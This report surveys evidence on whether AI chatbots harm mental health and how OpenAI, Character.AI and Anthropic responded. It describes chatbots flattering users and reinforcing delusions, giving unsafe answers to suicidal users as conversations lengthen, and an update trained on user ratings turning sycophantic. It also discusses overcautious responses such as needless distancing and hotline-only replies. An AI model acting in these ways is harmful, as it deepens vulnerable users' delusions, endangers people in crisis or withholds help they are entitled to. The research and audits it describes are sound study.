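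Morrin and colleagues call their findings "preliminary signal detection" and do not claim to show how common the harm is or what caused it. Two of the researchers receive OpenAI funding for other research, and the support group's chief executive is a co-author. The reports are a useful source of hypotheses and good evidence that some people suffered badly during heavy chatbot use, in some cases losing jobs or relationships or being admitted to hospital. But people found the form because they already blamed a chatbot, so the reports can't be used to test whether they were right.

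### What patient records add

Patient records cover everyone a hospital treats, including people who have never heard of AI psychosis, and they contain doctors' diagnoses. Researchers in Denmark searched the psychiatric records of nearly 54,000 patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", including misspellings. They found 181 relevant notes about 126 patients, according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*. Two researchers read the notes and identified 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them. Eleven of them had worsening delusions. Others had suicidal thoughts or eating disorders that appeared to get worse.

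Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who leads the group, calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*. Doctors probably did miss many cases, because a note mentions a chatbot only if the patient brings it up or someone asks. But two readers had to infer harm from brief notes, and some of the 38 patients might have got worse anyway. The number of notes about harm rose over time, which Østergaard partly attributes to greater awareness among staff. Some patients also seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms.

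The researchers say the Danish study does not show a direct causal link. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, omits this caution. It cites the study as evidence of "realized harm" and states that chatbot use has "directly led to" worse mental health and even suicides.

Zachary Bergson and colleagues carried out a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee and published the results in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. An earlier version, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, describes the method. The researchers searched for AI-related words and kept only patients with a primary diagnosis that included psychosis. Three raters then read the notes and sorted the 73 remaining patients into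 three groups:

| Group | Patients | Share in their first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis linked to chatbot use | 28 | 61% |
| Delusions about AI, but no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 29% |
| Chatbot use with no apparent link to the psychosis | 17 | 18% |

The 28 patients in the first group were 0.013% of the 215,712 people who received mental health care at the centre during the study, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). In 18 of the 28 (64%), the chatbot appeared to have amplified distorted ideas the patient already had. It seemed to have set off new symptoms in only three, according to Lee's Korean article about the study, *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (2026).

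The Danish rate, 0.07%, looks about five times as high as Vanderbilt's, but it includes several kinds of harm. The Danish rate for worsening delusions alone (11 patients) is 0.02%, fairly close to Vanderbilt's. Neither the Danish nor the Vanderbilt figure is a rate among chatbot users, because nobody knows how many of the patients used a chatbot.

These low rates help explain why clinicians have had such different experiences. The psychiatrist John Torous expected a wave of patients at his Boston hospital after reading about AI psychosis, but it "never came", according to Harvard's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026). Vanderbilt's clinicians, by contrast, began their study because they had noticed more patients with delusions about AI. At the rate Vanderbilt found, a clinic with 5,000 patients would expect fewer than one case in over three years.

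The high share of first episodes is the study's most interesting result. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, suggests that people in the early stages of psychosis are confused by what is happening and "hungry for answers", which a chatbot can supply at any hour. The result could also reflect age, since people having a first episode tend to be younger than other patients with psychosis and may use chatbots more. Doctors also tend to take a fuller history from new patients and may be more likely to ask them about chatbots. The comparison can't separate these explanations.

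Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers connect this with the model's known sycophancy. But that period made up about 57% of the time the study covered, so 16 of the 28 cases would fall in it if they were spread evenly. Growth in chatbot use and in doctors' awareness could easily explain the other eight.

### How many ChatGPT users are in distress?

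A developer can examine conversations that never come to a doctor's attention. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of distress. The last column applies them to the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI reported at the time:

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
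| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These figures don't estimate harm, though people often read them that way. A person who tells ChatGPT about a plan to end their life counts towards the 1.2 million whether the conversation made the danger worse, persuaded them to call a crisis line or had no effect. Many of these people would have been suicidal even if chatbots didn't exist. The figure for emotional attachment concerns attachment to the chatbot itself, but it doesn't show that those users were worse off either.

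The estimates are also uncertain as measures of distress. OpenAI used automated systems to find the conversations and says it had to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. Because these cases are so rare, even a tiny error rate has a large effect on the estimates. Suppose 2 in 10,000 users really showed signs of psychosis or mania and the system found all of them, but also wrongly flagged 5 in 10,000 of the others. OpenAI would report 0.07%, but about 70% of those users would be false positives. Nobody outside the company has verified the estimates.

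The estimates are still useful for planning. If the true numbers are even a small fraction of them, ChatGPT regularly talks to many thousands of people in a crisis, and what it writes to them matters. The estimates would be more useful as evidence of harm if OpenAI published how the rates changed when it replaced one model with another.

### What do chatbots write to vulnerable users?

Researchers can study how chatbots respond to people in distress without putting anyone at risk, by using a computer program to simulate the patient. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) simulated users with one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or an insecure way of relating to others. Each simulated user was also designed to seek one of six things from the chatbot, such as agreement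 with a harmful belief, help with a risky action or a relationship to depend on. Each of the resulting 30 types of user had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations.

An AI model played the user, with instructions to stay in character and try to provoke an unsafe answer. The conversation stopped when the model judged that it had succeeded, or after ten exchanges. Another model then scored the chatbot's behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). Scores were highest for simulated users with psychosis and mania, and generally rose as conversations went on. Simulated users with no mental health problem got significantly safer answers to the same kinds of request.

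Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average score, 1.02, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 at 3.02. xAI's Grok 4 scored worst. Newer models usually did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Because Anthropic's models had played the users and scored the answers, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 again with GPT-5 in both roles. Its score rose to 1.9, which is still low, but they did not retest the other eight chatbots this way, so the size of its lead is uncertain.

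Twenty-seven clinicians checked a sample of the scores. Their ratings correlated moderately with the model's (0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match), but the ratings of two clinicians judging the same exchange correlated less (0.41). The automated scoring is therefore about as reliable as a single clinician's, but experts often disagree about what counts as a harmful answer.

Smaller tests support the same conclusion. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* summarises a study in which three versions of ChatGPT often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate answers to messages typical of psychosis. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which every model went along with delusions to some extent. On average, the models offered help or a safety warning in only about 40% of the exchanges where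 one was needed.

Simulations show that a chatbot can behave badly with a vulnerable user, and they are a good way to compare models. They do not measure how often chatbots behave badly in real use, because the simulated users were trying to provoke bad behavior. Diel and colleagues point out that real people may also ignore a bad answer. Most tests begin with a blank conversation, but a real user may have months of chat history that affects what the chatbot writes.

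Analysing real conversations avoids some of these problems. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, reports that researchers analysing delusional users' chats found that chatbots frequently reinforced delusional and even dangerous beliefs. This is better evidence than a simulation that chatbots do this outside the laboratory. But the analysis covered people who had already become delusional. To find out whether reinforcement contributed to their delusions, researchers would also need the conversations of similar people who stayed well.

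### How a chatbot could strengthen a delusion

The leading explanation for these cases is that the user and the chatbot reinforce each other's statements. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) call this bidirectional belief amplification in *Technological folie à deux*. The title refers to a rare condition in which two people share a delusion and each keeps the other believing it.

The process starts with the sycophancy that a model acquires in training. Suppose a user writes that his colleagues stopped talking when he entered the room, and asks if they are plotting against him. A sycophantic chatbot replies that his suspicion makes sense. He becomes more certain, and his next message treats the plot as more of a fact. The chatbot generates each answer from the whole conversation so far, so the more he writes about the plot, the more likely the chatbot is to answer as if the plot were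 real. A friend would probably disagree at some point or end the conversation.

People with psychosis may be especially susceptible because they tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence. Those who are isolated also have fewer people to contradict the chatbot.

Dohnány and colleagues tested the idea by having two copies of a small OpenAI model talk to each other, one playing a user with some degree of paranoia and the other playing the chatbot. In more than 300 conversations of ten exchanges, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This shows that the loop can occur in text, but it is weak evidence about people because no human took part. The researchers also told the chatbot which personality to adopt, and one option was to reinforce paranoia.

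Many of the other findings fit this explanation. In the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, scores worsened during a conversation, most steeply for users with psychosis or mania. Most of the Vanderbilt cases involved ideas that the patient already had. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users drifting towards delusions over days or weeks, a pattern that a test of ten exchanges would miss. But a plausible mechanism is only one thing drug regulators consider when they assess a signal, and it can't replace a comparison between exposed and unexposed people.

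### Which came first, the distress or the chatbot?

All of this evidence is also compatible with reverse causation, in which illness leads to heavy chatbot use. Mania can keep a person talking to a chatbot all night, and someone who is depressed and avoiding friends may find a chatbot easier to talk to. Either person would show up in a survey or medical record as a heavy user with poor mental health.

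Researchers have studied emotional dependence more closely than other ways chatbots might harm mental health. Diel and colleagues found 119 papers on these possible harms, 36 of which were about emotional dependence and related problems. Nineteen of the 36 measured chatbot use and mental health at a single point in time. They generally found that people who scored higher for dependence were also lonelier, more anxious or more depressed, but this kind of study can't show which came first.

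The review describes a study in which Huang and colleagues measured anxiety, depression and dependence on chatbots twice in 3,843 adolescents. Anxiety and depression at the first measurement predicted dependence at the second, but dependence at the first did not predict later anxiety and depression. The adolescents seem to have been using chatbots to escape problems they already had. This is the review's best evidence for reverse causation, although two measurements can't capture effects that come and go quickly, and results from ordinary adolescents may not apply to people with severe mental illness.

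Causation can run both ways. A meta-analysis of 21 papers on loneliness, also in the review, found links in both directions. If a lonely person turns to a chatbot and then sees friends less, the distress came first and the chatbot still did harm. So a finding that distress comes first doesn't rule out harm from the chatbot, but it does mean a simple comparison of heavy and light users will exaggerate that harm.

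It is also unclear what these studies measure. Researchers adapted many of the questionnaires from ones about smartphone or internet addiction, and nobody has checked the results against a clinical diagnosis. One study found light to moderate dependence in 76% of 1,000 users, which suggests that its questionnaire counted a lot of ordinary use as dependence.

The review found much less evidence on psychosis. Six of the seven papers on it were theoretical and the seventh was a simulation, so the Danish and Vanderbilt studies are not among them. Diel and colleagues did not assess the quality of the papers they included, and they deliberately left out research on benefits, so the review can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

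### What have randomised experiments found?

Random assignment solves the problem of reverse causation because it makes the groups similar at the start. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI used it in a four-week trial with 981 participants in 2025. According to Diel and colleagues, the conditions the researchers assigned had no significant effect. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse social and psychological outcomes and were more dependent on it.

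The second finding has received more attention, but this part of the trial shows only a correlation, because researchers did not randomly assign how much people chose to use the chatbot. People who were already doing poorly may have used it more. Dohnány and colleagues note that the most isolated participants accounted for much of the link between heavy use and poor outcomes.

The first finding is also weak evidence of safety. The trial compared ways of using ChatGPT, such as text and voice, but had no group that didn't use it. If every version had made people slightly lonelier, the comparison would have missed it. A trial of this size also couldn't detect rare harms. If a month of use triggered psychosis in one person in 10,000, there would probably be no cases among 981 participants.

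In newer experiments, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., 2026), people discussed personal conflicts with either a sycophantic model or a less agreeable one. Those who used the sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. This is direct evidence that a chatbot's agreement can change what people believe about their own lives, a central step in the proposed mechanism for delusions. However, these changes concerned ordinary disagreements and were far milder than psychosis, and the researchers measured them soon after the conversation.

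The review found the strongest evidence for a different harm. In a few experiments, people who had used a chatbot for a mental task later did worse on similar tasks. That may matter for schools, but it is not evidence about mental illness.

### What comparison would reveal an effect?

We need better comparisons to tell whether chatbots contribute to suicide. Worldwide, about 9 in 100,000 people die by suicide each year. If a billion people use chatbots and have the worldwide suicide rate, about 90,000 users will die by suicide this year, or some 1,700 a week, even if chatbots have no effect. Many of them will have used a chatbot in their last days because they used one most days, and some will have written to it about how they felt.

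If chatbots raised or lowered the risk by 5%, there would be about 87 more or fewer deaths a week. Either effect would matter a great deal, but news reports and lawsuits cover too few of the deaths to reveal it. The background rate among users may also be higher or lower than 9, since users differ from the general population in age, country and health. A small error in that rate could hide an effect of this size.

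Comparing the suicide rate among users with the rate among non-users runs into reverse causation again. A better study would follow people with similar psychiatric histories and look at what happened after some of them started using a chatbot or using one much more. Researchers could also compare periods of heavy and light use in the same person, which would rule out fixed differences between people, such as family history, though a new manic episode could still have caused the heavy use.

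Sudden changes to a chatbot offer another way to test causation, because users don't choose when they happen. Suppose a developer replaced a model overnight, and psychiatric emergencies jumped that week among its users but not among users of other chatbots. Reverse causation would be an unlikely explanation. Researchers used the same design, an interrupted time series, to study the antidepressant warning, but with a weaker comparison group. A chatbot study would require linking usage records to health records, which raises serious privacy problems.

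The most convincing study would randomly assign users to the current model or to one designed to be less sycophantic. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference in suicides, researchers would need to follow about 18 million people in each group for a year. ChatGPT has enough users, but OpenAI doesn't normally find out when one of them dies. Researchers could get a result much faster by comparing how many users the developer's systems flag for possible psychosis or mania. If the systems flag 0.07% of weekly users, a trial with about 2.4 million people in each group could detect a 10% difference in a single week.

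However, the model could change what users write without changing how ill they are. People might confide less in a chatbot that disagrees with them, and the number of flagged conversations would fall even if nobody was better off, so a developer would also need to survey some of the users. The trial would compare only two models, so it couldn't show whether people would be better off with no chatbot.

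### Delusions, suicide and dependence

The evidence is strongest for **delusions**. Chatbots have reinforced real users' delusions in chat logs and done the same in controlled simulations, and doctors in two countries have independently linked this reinforcement to patients who got worse. Chatbots have probably made some existing delusions more severe or harder to give up. The evidence that they cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well is much weaker, since it comes from a few cases in which other causes were usually present. Nobody has a credible estimate of how often either happens.

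The evidence on **suicide** is a weak signal. It consists mainly of allegations in lawsuits, a few reports from bereaved people, some patient records and tests in which chatbots responded badly to simulated users in crisis. No study has compared suicide rates in a way that could isolate the effect of chatbots. Some users say that a chatbot made them less suicidal, so even the direction of the overall effect is unknown. A single conversation can still reveal a problem alarming enough to need fixing, whatever the overall effect is.

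**Dependence** is the most researched harm, but the results are hard to interpret. Some people clearly become attached to chatbots in ways that worry them, and distressed people are more likely to do so. The study of adolescents suggests that distress usually comes first, and the trial by MIT and OpenAI couldn't show that chatbot use makes people lonelier. The experiments on sycophancy give developers a more specific reason for concern, because agreeable answers made people less willing to repair a relationship and also made them want to use the chatbot again.

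## What did chatbot developers do when signs of harm appeared?

Most studies on chatbots and mental illness appeared in 2026. Developers made many of their main decisions earlier, when they had little evidence beyond user complaints, the impressions of a few employees and, later, lawsuits. OpenAI's decisions are the best documented. The company published several accounts of them, and *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

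### Early warnings at OpenAI

Some OpenAI employees were worried about vulnerable users before ChatGPT existed. In 2020, Replika, an app for creating AI companions, ran on OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how OpenAI's model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Some of her colleagues argued that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways. Krueger later told the Times that some harm to users had been foreseen.

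In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a burst of strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few senior staff to look into it.

The emails were a weak signal because they came from a tiny share of users, some of whom may already have been unwell, and described wonderful conversations rather than injuries. But OpenAI could have searched its own records to check how common such conversations were. At the time, its investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

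### The April 2025 update

A month later OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update went wrong. During training, several "reward signals" score a model's answers for qualities such as accuracy and safety, and the model learns to give more of the kinds of answers that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

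The new version did well in OpenAI's standard tests. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users liked it, and four employees told the Times that these users were also more likely to come back every day.

OpenAI wrote that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss that problem. Perhaps the discussion never reached the formal review, but if the employees are right, the warning was more specific than OpenAI's account suggests.

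OpenAI did not require new versions to pass a sycophancy test before release, although its own guidelines told models to avoid sycophancy. Anthropic, a competitor, developed a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April because users who had tried it liked it.

The company later called this "the wrong call", and it was a poor decision even on the evidence available then. The A/B test results were not evidence against sycophancy, since users would probably also have liked an overly flattering chatbot. The testers' unease was weak evidence, but it was enough to justify a short delay, because users already had a working version and would have lost little by waiting a few weeks while the company tested for the problem.

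### A fast withdrawal, back to a flawed version

Users immediately complained that the updated ChatGPT was absurdly flattering. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April to limit the problem, and the next day began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said the updated model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and acknowledged that this could affect mental health.

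The withdrawal was quick, but it only partly solved the problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had publicly described as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't want to lose that version's improvements in maths, science and coding. Hundreds of millions of people therefore continued to use a model that its developer considered too agreeable.

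The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Like other collections of cases, this one can't show how many of the crises would have happened without ChatGPT.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block a launch if proxy measures or testers' impressions suggested a problem with the model's behaviour, even when A/B tests looked good. This committed the company to acting on weak signals, but only for new releases, not for models already in use.

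### What changed between August and October 2025?

OpenAI next responded publicly on 4 August 2025, when it acknowledged in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, though it called such cases rare. It also began reminding users to take breaks during long sessions. Later that month, it made GPT-5 the default model. GPT-5 was less sycophantic and more willing to challenge delusions.

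Also in August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped him end his life. On 26 August the company published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which disclosed that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken during long conversations. The chatbot might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentioned suicide, but give an unsafe answer many messages later. OpenAI had planned to write more on the subject after its next major update, but said it was publishing early because of "recent heartbreaking cases".

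The headline of Psychiatric Times' *OpenAI Finally Admits ChatGPT Causes Psychiatric Harm* (2025) overstates what OpenAI admitted. OpenAI had admitted that its safeguards sometimes failed, but not that the failures made anyone ill.

A week later, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set out OpenAI's plans for the next 120 days. The company introduced parental controls in September, and by the end of that month it was testing a system that moved sensitive messages to a model better suited to them. After GPT-4o users reacted strongly to the switch, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained in a statement reprinted by Willison (2025) that it was temporary and applied to one message at a time.

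On 3 October OpenAI updated GPT-5 to recognise distress better and respond more safely. It later published three kinds of evidence that the update had worked, all reported as falls in the share of answers that didn't meet its standards:

| Type of conversation | Real conversations, compared with August's GPT-5 | OpenAI's automated test, compared with August's GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o |
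|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 89% (from 73% of answers to 8%) | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% (from 23% to 9%) | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 94% (from 50% to 3%) | 42% |

The clinicians found the smallest improvement in every category. This is surprising because they compared the update with GPT-4o, an older model that OpenAI itself considered worse than the August version of GPT-5. They may have seen different or harder conversations. OpenAI may also have trained the model to meet the same definitions used in its automated test, which would inflate the test's results. It is probably safer to rely on the clinicians' figures, although the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. None of the three measures tracked whether users' health improved.

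An outside comparison partly supported the claim that GPT-5 was safer. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology, worked with Stanford psychiatrists in October to compare it with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab involved, told the Times that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but still couldn't pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation.

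### Pressure to make ChatGPT warmer again

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend, and after users objected, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. In mid-October Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. He offered no evidence that fewer users were being harmed, and the improvements OpenAI published later that month concerned the model's answers rather than outcomes for users.

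Also in October, Turley declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees. He told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI says that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful, which is surely true of many. But daily users would also increase if more people became dependent on it, so the company needs other measures to distinguish dependence from usefulness.

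OpenAI also planned an "adult mode" that would allow erotic conversations. In January 2026, the council of outside well-being experts it had announced in October unanimously opposed the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The advisers feared that users would become emotionally dependent and that minors would get around the age limit. NDTV reports that OpenAI's age-estimation system had mistaken minors for adults in about 12% of tests, and that OpenAI delayed the launch. The company held back because of expert judgment before anyone had used the feature, which it had failed to do in April 2025.

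### Character.AI closes open-ended chat to minors

Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, took a stronger step than OpenAI. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued the company, alleging that its chatbots had contributed to his death. That December, Character.AI announced a separate, more restricted model for teenagers. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18 by 25 November and limit their chats to two hours a day until then. Teenagers could still use its characters in other ways, such as making videos and stories.

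Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators as its reasons for closing the feature. It mentioned a concern that open-ended chat might affect teenagers even when its content filters worked perfectly. If that concern is correct, closing the feature makes more sense than improving the filters. But the company did not publish a study showing that the chats made its teenage users worse off, or that ending the chats would help them.

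### Anthropic tells Claude to discourage dependence

Anthropic acted to limit users' dependence on its chatbot, Claude, without a public scandal about the chatbot. In October 2025 it gave Claude a memory of users' earlier conversations and new instructions for using that memory. A user obtained and published the instructions, which required Claude to be especially careful not to let users become emotionally attached to it or dependent on it. Claude was to avoid mirroring users' emotions and to watch for "dependency indicators", such as a user writing that talking to Claude helped.

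Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objected that the instructions were unnecessary and harmful. He assumed that Anthropic was afraid of repeating what happened with GPT-4o, but argued that the current model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was already among the least sycophantic and that Anthropic capped the length of conversations. He thought the instructions would make Claude distant in many harmless conversations and might make it less helpful to the few people who were at risk. He suggested that if Anthropic had to act, it could use a separate system to detect worrying chats and leave the others alone.

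The audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best, supports Mowshowitz's description of the model, but it couldn't show whether a memory of past chats would make users more dependent. Mowshowitz conceded that Anthropic's staff might know of problems he didn't. His objection to the example is stronger, because plenty of people who aren't dependent on a chatbot would write that talking to it helps, and treating the remark as a warning sign would produce many false alarms. Anthropic could have tested both claims by giving the instructions to a random half of users.

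### OpenAI's measures in 2026

On 20 January 2026 OpenAI began estimating which of its users were under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that the system uses how old an account is, when the user is active, how they use ChatGPT and what age they gave. Users whose age is unclear get a more restricted version of ChatGPT, so OpenAI chose to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer teenagers. Adults placed in the restricted version by mistake can prove their age with a selfie.

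OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models now had the warmth people had liked in GPT-4o, and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The announcement didn't mention harm. According to OODA Loop's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, unnamed sources said OpenAI removed the model because the company had struggled to contain its potential for harmful outcomes. Both explanations may be true. With hundreds of millions of daily users, 0.1% is several hundred thousand people, some of whom were deeply attached to the model.

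In May OpenAI introduced two measures for people at risk of suicide. One of them, described in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), is an optional feature that lets adults name someone for the company to alert. If an automated system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may contact this person. A trained reviewer then decides whether to send a short message, which doesn't include any of the conversation. Human review should reduce false alarms, but the feature can help only people who set it up in advance, and the most isolated users may have nobody to name.

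The other measure dealt with the weakness in long conversations that OpenAI had disclosed the previous August. ChatGPT now keeps short, temporary notes on earlier signs of serious danger, so it can recognise when an ordinary-looking request is risky. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the latest changes improved safe responses by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. This figure is hard to interpret without a starting rate, because a rise from 20% to 30% and a rise from 60% to 90% are both 50% improvements.

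OpenAI also checked whether the notes made ordinary conversations worse, and found that users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without them. Developers rarely publish this kind of check for false alarms. The notes cover only suicide, self-harm and violence towards others, and not delusions, where the evidence that chatbots cause harm is strongest.

On 18 August OpenAI launched a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Its guidelines rule out romantic language, any suggestion that ChatGPT has feelings, and answers that would make a teenager emotionally dependent on it. OpenAI also began publishing test results for under-18s. In October, Common Sense Media reported that some protections did not work as intended and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it had a safe product for teenagers, according to Fortune's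 *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

### What do the lawsuits allege that OpenAI knew?

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, alleges that they ignored warnings from inside and outside the company and concealed serious risks from the public. Eight more states filed suits on 14 October, alleging that the harms were foreseeable and that OpenAI misled people about how well it tested ChatGPT.

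*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states' complaints cite whistleblowers and others inside OpenAI to argue that the company should have known of the dangers. The complaints also treat sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to make them dependent. The states share the same lawyers, and large parts of their complaints are identical, so the suits are not eight independent investigations.

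OpenAI has mostly replied in general terms. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), it asked people to reserve judgment on the private lawsuits because the first filings often leave out relevant circumstances. In response to the eight states' lawsuit, it said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system could be perfect. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) predicts that the company will argue in court that the people who were harmed were in crisis long before they used ChatGPT. That may be true of many of them, but a chatbot can still make an existing crisis worse.

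The published evidence supports part of what the states allege. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risks to vulnerable users for years. Its leaders knew of strange conversations by March 2025 and knew by the end of April that GPT-4o was too sycophantic. The evidence doesn't show that they knew ChatGPT was making people psychotic or suicidal, and researchers still haven't established that it does. The evidence also doesn't show that OpenAI made the model sycophantic on purpose. The company's explanation, that it gave too much weight to users' approval, fits what employees told the Times. The stronger criticism is that OpenAI had reason to look for harm in its own data and was slow to do so.

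### Which actions were fast?

The table measures each delay from the earliest relevant signal on the public record. Developers may have known of some problems sooner.

| Action | Earlier signal | Delay | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdraws the GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Users' complaints after release | About 3 days | The model was too agreeable |
| OpenAI makes GPT-5 the default, August 2025 | Emails to Altman in March | 5 months | A better model, with less sycophancy |
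| OpenAI adds parental controls, September 2025 | Raine lawsuit in August | About 1 month | To give parents more insight and control |
| OpenAI updates GPT-5, October 2025 | Emails to Altman in March | 7 months | To recognise distress better |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors, November 2025 | Lawsuit in October 2024 | 13 months | News reports and regulators' questions |
| OpenAI retires GPT-4o, February 2026 | Altman calls recent versions too sycophantic, April 2025 | Over 9 months | Better successors and little remaining use |
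| OpenAI adds safety notes across chats, May 2026 | OpenAI discloses weaker safeguards in long chats, August 2025 | Nearly 9 months | To recognise risk that builds up over time |

OpenAI moved fastest when the problem was obvious to ordinary users and it could restore an earlier version. Most of the slower measures required new training or new systems, so some of the delay was unavoidable. But that doesn't explain why OpenAI wasn't searching conversations for signs of distress in the spring of 2025, when it already had systems that searched them for other harms.

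Publicity and lawsuits affected when the companies acted. OpenAI acknowledged recent cases had led it to publish its August statement early, and Character.AI cited news reports and regulators when it announced its age limit. But OpenAI had started some of this work before the Raine family sued it. In June 2025, two months before the suit, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told colleagues what his team was doing for vulnerable users.

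No developer discussed here appears to have published in advance what evidence of mental health harm would make it withdraw or restrict a model. OpenAI's framework for deciding whether models are too dangerous to release concentrates on catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. In April 2025, ten days before the GPT-4o update, the company removed "mass manipulation" from the framework, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. OpenAI has included emotional reliance and mental health emergencies in its standard safety tests since October 2025, but it hasn't said what score would stop a launch. It has also promised to act on testers' impressions, without specifying how many testers must object or how serious their concerns must be. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI kept GPT-4o for so long because it considered the evidence of harm too weak, or because users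 would have been angry to lose it.

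## What can acting too early cost users?

Users' anger when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o doesn't show that the decision harmed them. Critics of the antidepressant warning say it kept young people from treatment they needed. Similarly, a distressed person might stop confiding in a chatbot that was helping, or never start, and find nothing as good. A developer could cause this by withdrawing a model, making it refuse certain subjects, answering any mention of sadness with a hotline number, or leading users to fear a visit from the police. These harms are all plausible, but most of the evidence for them is as weak as the early evidence that chatbots cause harm.

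### Who turns to chatbots in distress?

*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 and found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) reported 13.1% earlier that year. The increase seems to be among occasional users. In both surveys, between 8% and 9% of all respondents asked for such advice at least once a month, though the questions differed slightly.

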